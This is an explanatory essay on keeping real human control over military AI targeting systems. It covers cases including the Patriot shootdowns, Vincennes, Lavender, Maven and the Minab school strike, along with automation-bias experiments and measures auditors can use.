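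Limits may also appear outside the rules of engagement. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* has a separate section on restrictions that resemble rules of engagement, so an investigator should ask for every order that applied to a strike.

Before an operation, staffs can check draft rules for ambiguous wording by giving them to two crews in separate rooms and asking what each would do in the same ten situations. If one crew would launch and the other would call the battalion commander, the rule for that situation needs rewriting.

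## Organisational culture and whether human checks work

Two crews can understand an order the same way and still behave differently when they are busy, because orders seldom cover what happens to an officer who slows everyone down. That depends on organisational culture, the habits and expectations that people in a unit share. Four parts of this culture directly affect human control: what superiors reward, who may object to a strike, how people report errors, and how far they trust a machine when they have no specific reason to doubt it.

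Suppose two brigades use System B under identical rules. In the first, the colonel reads out every morning how many targets each officer approved, and anyone who reports a bad proposal must fill in a six-page form. In the second, the colonel asks which proposals were wrong and sends the answers to the engineers. Officers in the first brigade will probably learn to approve more targets and report fewer bad proposals, even without being ordered to.

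### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are very similar weapon systems that the two services have used for decades. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them automatically while a person watches. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services use them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
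| What the machine can do | Anything from helping a crew identify a radar track to firing unless someone halts it | Much the same, through settings that the crew can combine |
| Usual practice | Army guidance of 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a track, even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it consisted of rote drills and neglected judgment | Manuals warned that equipment fails and stressed the crew's own responsibility |
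| Likelier mistake | Accepting a wrong identification | Overriding a right one |

The Army had its default because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide, and a battery whose crew stops to discuss it may be destroyed. But crews also learned from the default what to expect from the machine and from themselves.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets, nine of which were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

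The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software badly suited to the mission. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the board counted nine missile attacks that Patriot might have had to stop in the first 30 days, against 41,000 aircraft sorties. A system that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its reported missiles would be aircraft, almost all of them friendly. Crews who had trained to expect missiles started from the wrong assumption.

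The general in charge of air defence artillery had already asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into crew performance. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and an "unwarranted trust in automation".

Breaking Defense reports that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control, which makes it the more instructive of the two losses. In some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semi-automatic mode, and the approval step failed because a person confirmed the wrong identification. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. System B's officer could end up in the same position, whatever the rules of engagement require.

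In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) puts more of the blame for such accidents on how armed forces buy and develop software. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot computer lost precision after running too long without a restart, and an Iraqi missile got through and killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they doubted that any crew would leave the computer on for so long. Ding argues that a better Army culture would not have prevented this.

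That is convincing for a fault no crew could see. It is less convincing for 2003, when the default mode and the training affected what crews did with the information on their screens. The two explanations also overlap, because engineers can only learn how crews use a system in practice if somebody tells them, and a unit that reports nothing leaves them without that information.

### Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

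The displays may have made this easier, because they showed the altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling. Sailors had to work that out by comparing one reading with the next during a battle.

Doubting the machine also does not settle what a crew should do instead, and a service can be sceptical of its equipment while still having a default that favours firing. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but added that if time was short and the right reply did not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The manual cannot explain the shootdown, which happened three years earlier.

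Accidents are thin evidence about culture, because nobody counts the errors that crews catch. Experiments can count both.

### What experiments on automation bias have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. People show it when they follow wrong advice and when they miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

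*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, still serves as a baseline for newer work. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If this holds for soldiers, a half-day introduction to AI could leave an officer more trusting of it than no training would.

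That survey tested the general public in 2022. In May 2025 researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also been to university and were no older than 25. Everyone had either seven or ten seconds to compare the wings and tail with a guide. Across all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the trials where the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

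The cadets also changed their minds more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to how often the public changed their minds. This is a good reason to show System B's officer the software's test results, as long as they are honestly reported.

Both groups kept their first answer after correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the study counts as algorithm aversion. This probably overstates their distrust because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include trials in which the first answer already matched the advice.

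The experiment also made automation bias less likely than it would be in many headquarters, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In a headquarters, an officer may see a farmhouse already labelled "enemy command post" before forming an opinion. Medical research suggests how much this could matter. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

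In the earlier example, six of System B's 120 proposals in each shift are wrong. The table applies the error rates from these experiments to those six.

| If the officer performed like | Wrong answers when the advice was wrong | Errors approved per shift |
|---|---|---|
| The West Point cadets | 8% | 0.5 |
| The young, university-educated public | 18% | 1.1 |
| The very experienced radiologists | 54% | 3.3 |
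| The inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 4.8 |

None of these figures is a forecast, because spotting an aircraft's tail in ten seconds is unlike judging a building from old reports, and some of the radiologists' errors would have happened without any advice. But because the figures vary nearly tenfold, a ministry needs to run a trial with its own screen and officers.

Experience is an unreliable safeguard too. It helped the radiologists, but *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss things the automation had not flagged.

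Two other experiments concern conditions that a commander can change. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then faced an invented dilemma in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human moved towards that option. Of the 30 who moved, 28 moved again when the same adviser recommended the opposite. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds anyway. Still, cadets seem to have been about as open to a person's recommendation as to a robot's, so the choice of default ranking in System B deserves a commander's attention.

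The other experiment, reported in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), had people search for undersea threats with and without automatic cues as they grew tired. The cues did not improve the performance of alert operators. As operators tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An officer late in a long shift may therefore feel more confident about approvals that should be rechecked.

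Workload can have a similar effect. Chiou and Lee warn in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* that too much information can tire people, so that they hand work to the machine and give up their sense of responsibility for it.

### Lavender: seconds per target, or a commander's threshold

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its partner site Local Call reported, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew that roughly one in ten of the software's identifications was wrong.

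The Israeli army denied this. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the software exists and that people took part in the decisions, but they disagree about what those people did. The army has not published the logs that could settle the question.

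Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the reports that officers made decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Relying on a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders chose to accept. This would mean that the problem lay with the commanders' choices rather than with automation bias among the officers. If a commander accepts a list on which one name in ten is wrong, an officer who follows procedure perfectly will still approve wrong names, and more training for that officer would not prevent it.

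### Maven in the war against Iran

Senior American officials have confirmed that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, targeting software that NATO has also bought, in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the system identified high-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

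That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every 3.3 minutes over the month. Like the figures for the first 96 hours, these rates are weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a decision, partly because planners can prepare fixed targets months ahead. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) pointed out in March that outsiders did not know exactly how the forces were using Maven.

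The drop in staff is a better reason for concern. Before the war, about 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 probably moved data and checked nothing, but with so few people left, each has far more to notice.

The public evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate, as its supporters expect, is weak. Air Force Times cites figures from 2024 in which human analysts were right 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, though the software may have improved since. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied Maven's early use in Somalia, where civilian harm rose, and found no evidence that the software had reduced that harm. The United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the rise cannot be attributed to the software alone.

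### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. The next day, ProPublica reports, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war. By July, according to the Associated Press (2026), the administration had neither accepted blame nor published any findings.

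Satellite images help explain the mistake. The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, until a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the rest. By 2026 the school had its own website. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, an intelligence analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who chose the target, because their systems did not exchange data.

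AI's part is much less certain, and the accounts conflict. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blame people and outdated information. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* also considers human error the key factor. The headline of Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) goes further than its text, which lists old intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Those findings come from Bloomberg's reporting on an unreleased Pentagon review.

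These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Software that draws on an outdated database will recommend outdated targets, and a reviewer who consults the same database will not see the error. Whether that counts as human or machine error depends partly on how the terms are defined. The check failed because it relied on the same source as the recommendation.

The military's response could repeat this failure or fix it. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence. If two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% get past both, but if both rely on the same outdated record, the figure stays near 10%. More AI would therefore help if it compared this week's satellite image with the one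 on file or searched for a school's website, but would add almost nothing if it only reread the target file. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) raises a related objection to human oversight of AI agents, since people would have to oversee them through other AI tools that also interpret what they report.

How an organisation handles a mistake like this affects whether it catches the next one. Citing three sources, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages of the damage assessment were complete within a week and pointed to American responsibility. For months afterwards, leaders held off on ordering the standard third stage, a review of the intelligence. Meanwhile, other planners may have been using records with the same flaw.

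### Who takes the blame

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. He is probably right, but that does not show the person had any real control. Someone who saw a current target file, an old image and no trace of the 2019 note had little reason to reject the target. Blaming that person alone would make them a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that should be shared by the people who never connected the databases or ordered a fresh comparison of images.

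There will still be pressure to find someone to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany, found that people held a team of humans and robots about as responsible for harm in a military scenario as an all-human team. In another experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw an AI and had a real choice divided responsibility among themselves, the AI and its developer. The paper argues that it would be unreasonable to hold overseers morally responsible if the system left them only one suitable option.

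A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths at Minab and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An individual's guilt would depend on what that person knew and what risk they accepted. An investigator should therefore start by asking who could have found out that the building was a school, and what they would have had to do to check.

### The case for speed

This does not prove that more human checking is always better. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data. Distrusting a good system can kill people, just as trusting a bad one can, and so can hesitation. When the Iraqi jet attacked the *Stark* in 1987, the crew did not fire in its own defence, and 37 sailors died. Patriot's automatic mode also helped to stop nine ballistic missiles in 2003. For System B, if a rocket launcher needs three minutes to fire on a town and drive away, an officer who takes four minutes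 to check it will be too late to stop the attack.

The argument applies to targets that are about to do harm or disappear, and much less to a building that has stood in the same place for years. In Minab, another hour of delay for checking would not have caused any deaths, and the warning had been on file since 2019. A force can therefore agree in advance on short checks for launchers and incoming missiles without relaxing System B's rules for buildings. It should not let the pace it uses for urgent targets become its habit for all targets.

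Speed can also be less useful than it seems. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the claim that the pace was a military necessity, though it does not show that slower targeting would have worked better.

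### Lawyers and civilian-protection staff

A check also needs staff to carry it out, and since 2025 the Pentagon has cut or redirected some of those staff. In February of that year, Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to replace the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In September he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges.

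Replacing three senior lawyers may change what a brigade's legal adviser expects to happen after saying no, even though the law and the adviser's post remain the same. Lending 600 lawyers to hear immigration cases more directly reduces the number available to review strikes, though not all of them would have worked on targeting.

In March 2025, news organisations reported that the Pentagon planned to close its office for reducing civilian harm and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advised commands and spread lessons from past strikes. Because a statute requires the centre to exist, the department could shrink it more easily than abolish it. Erfan describes the civilian-protection office as "gutted" by the time of the Minab strike.

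If the account of the unreleased review is right, investigators saw the staffing cuts as a contributing cause. The cuts cannot be the whole explanation, because the analyst's note had gone unseen for about six years, under three administrations, before they happened. A full staff might have caught the error by comparing the target list with public information about schools, but it had not done so earlier.

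Brian Hudson's opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. A rule that stopped the whole campaign would be hard to defend, because an enemy could trigger it by hiding among civilians or inventing casualties. A narrower rule seems workable. After Minab, it could have suspended strikes on buildings whose files nobody had compared with a recent image, while allowing strikes on launchers and ships to continue.

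### Signs that an auditor can measure

No agreed measures exist for telling real control from nominal control. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, which summarises a symposium with 180 participants, called for robust ones. An auditor can still learn a good deal from records that software like System B should keep anyway.

| What to measure | Warning sign | Why it can mislead |
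|---|---|---|
| Seconds per decision | Many approvals take far less time than a proper check took in trials | Officers may have studied the target elsewhere, or left it open on the screen while they drank coffee |
| Rejection rate | Close to zero, although tests found errors | Someone may have removed the bad proposals earlier, and the tests may not match this theatre |
| Planted errors caught | Officers approve proposals that the auditor knows to be false | Officers may learn to recognise the plants, which must never reach a weapon |
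| Second sources opened | Officers rarely look beyond the software's own evidence | Opening a video is no proof of watching it, and the source may share the same flaw |
| Faults reported | Far fewer than tests or repair records imply | Conditions may be easier than in the tests, or crews may not notice the faults |
| What happened to people who objected | Transfers or poor appraisals soon after an objection | Numbers are small, and there may be other reasons |

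A rejection rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. Suppose an officer reviewed 700 proposals and rejected four, and trials had found that 5% of the software's proposals were wrong. About 35 of the 700 were probably wrong, so even if all four rejections were right, the officer approved about 31 errors. If the software were wrong only 0.5% of the time, a careful officer would reject about four.

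Planting errors is the most direct test because the auditor knows the right answer. The auditor needs to plant many of them, though. If officers catch 18 out of 20, the rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 out of 200, it narrows to about 85% to 94%. The auditor also has to vary the type of error, since an officer who spots every misplaced map reference may still miss a school.

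Unreported faults are easiest to find with System C, because every prediction can be checked against a real part. If the mechanics' records show 60 wrong predictions in a year and the engineers received five reports, 55 went unreported. The reason might be fear, a poorly designed form or a belief that nobody reads the reports, so the auditor has to ask the mechanics. With System B, the truth about a target may never be known, so a low number of reported errors is much weaker evidence that few errors occurred.

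All these measures lose value once they become targets. If a headquarters demands that officers reject 5% of proposals, they will reject 5%, which may include a proposal to strike a launcher that is about to fire. An auditor should combine several measures, change the planted errors often, and keep individual results away from the colonel who writes the officers' appraisals. The auditor should also examine the colonel's own record, starting with how many proposals each officer received and who decided on that number.
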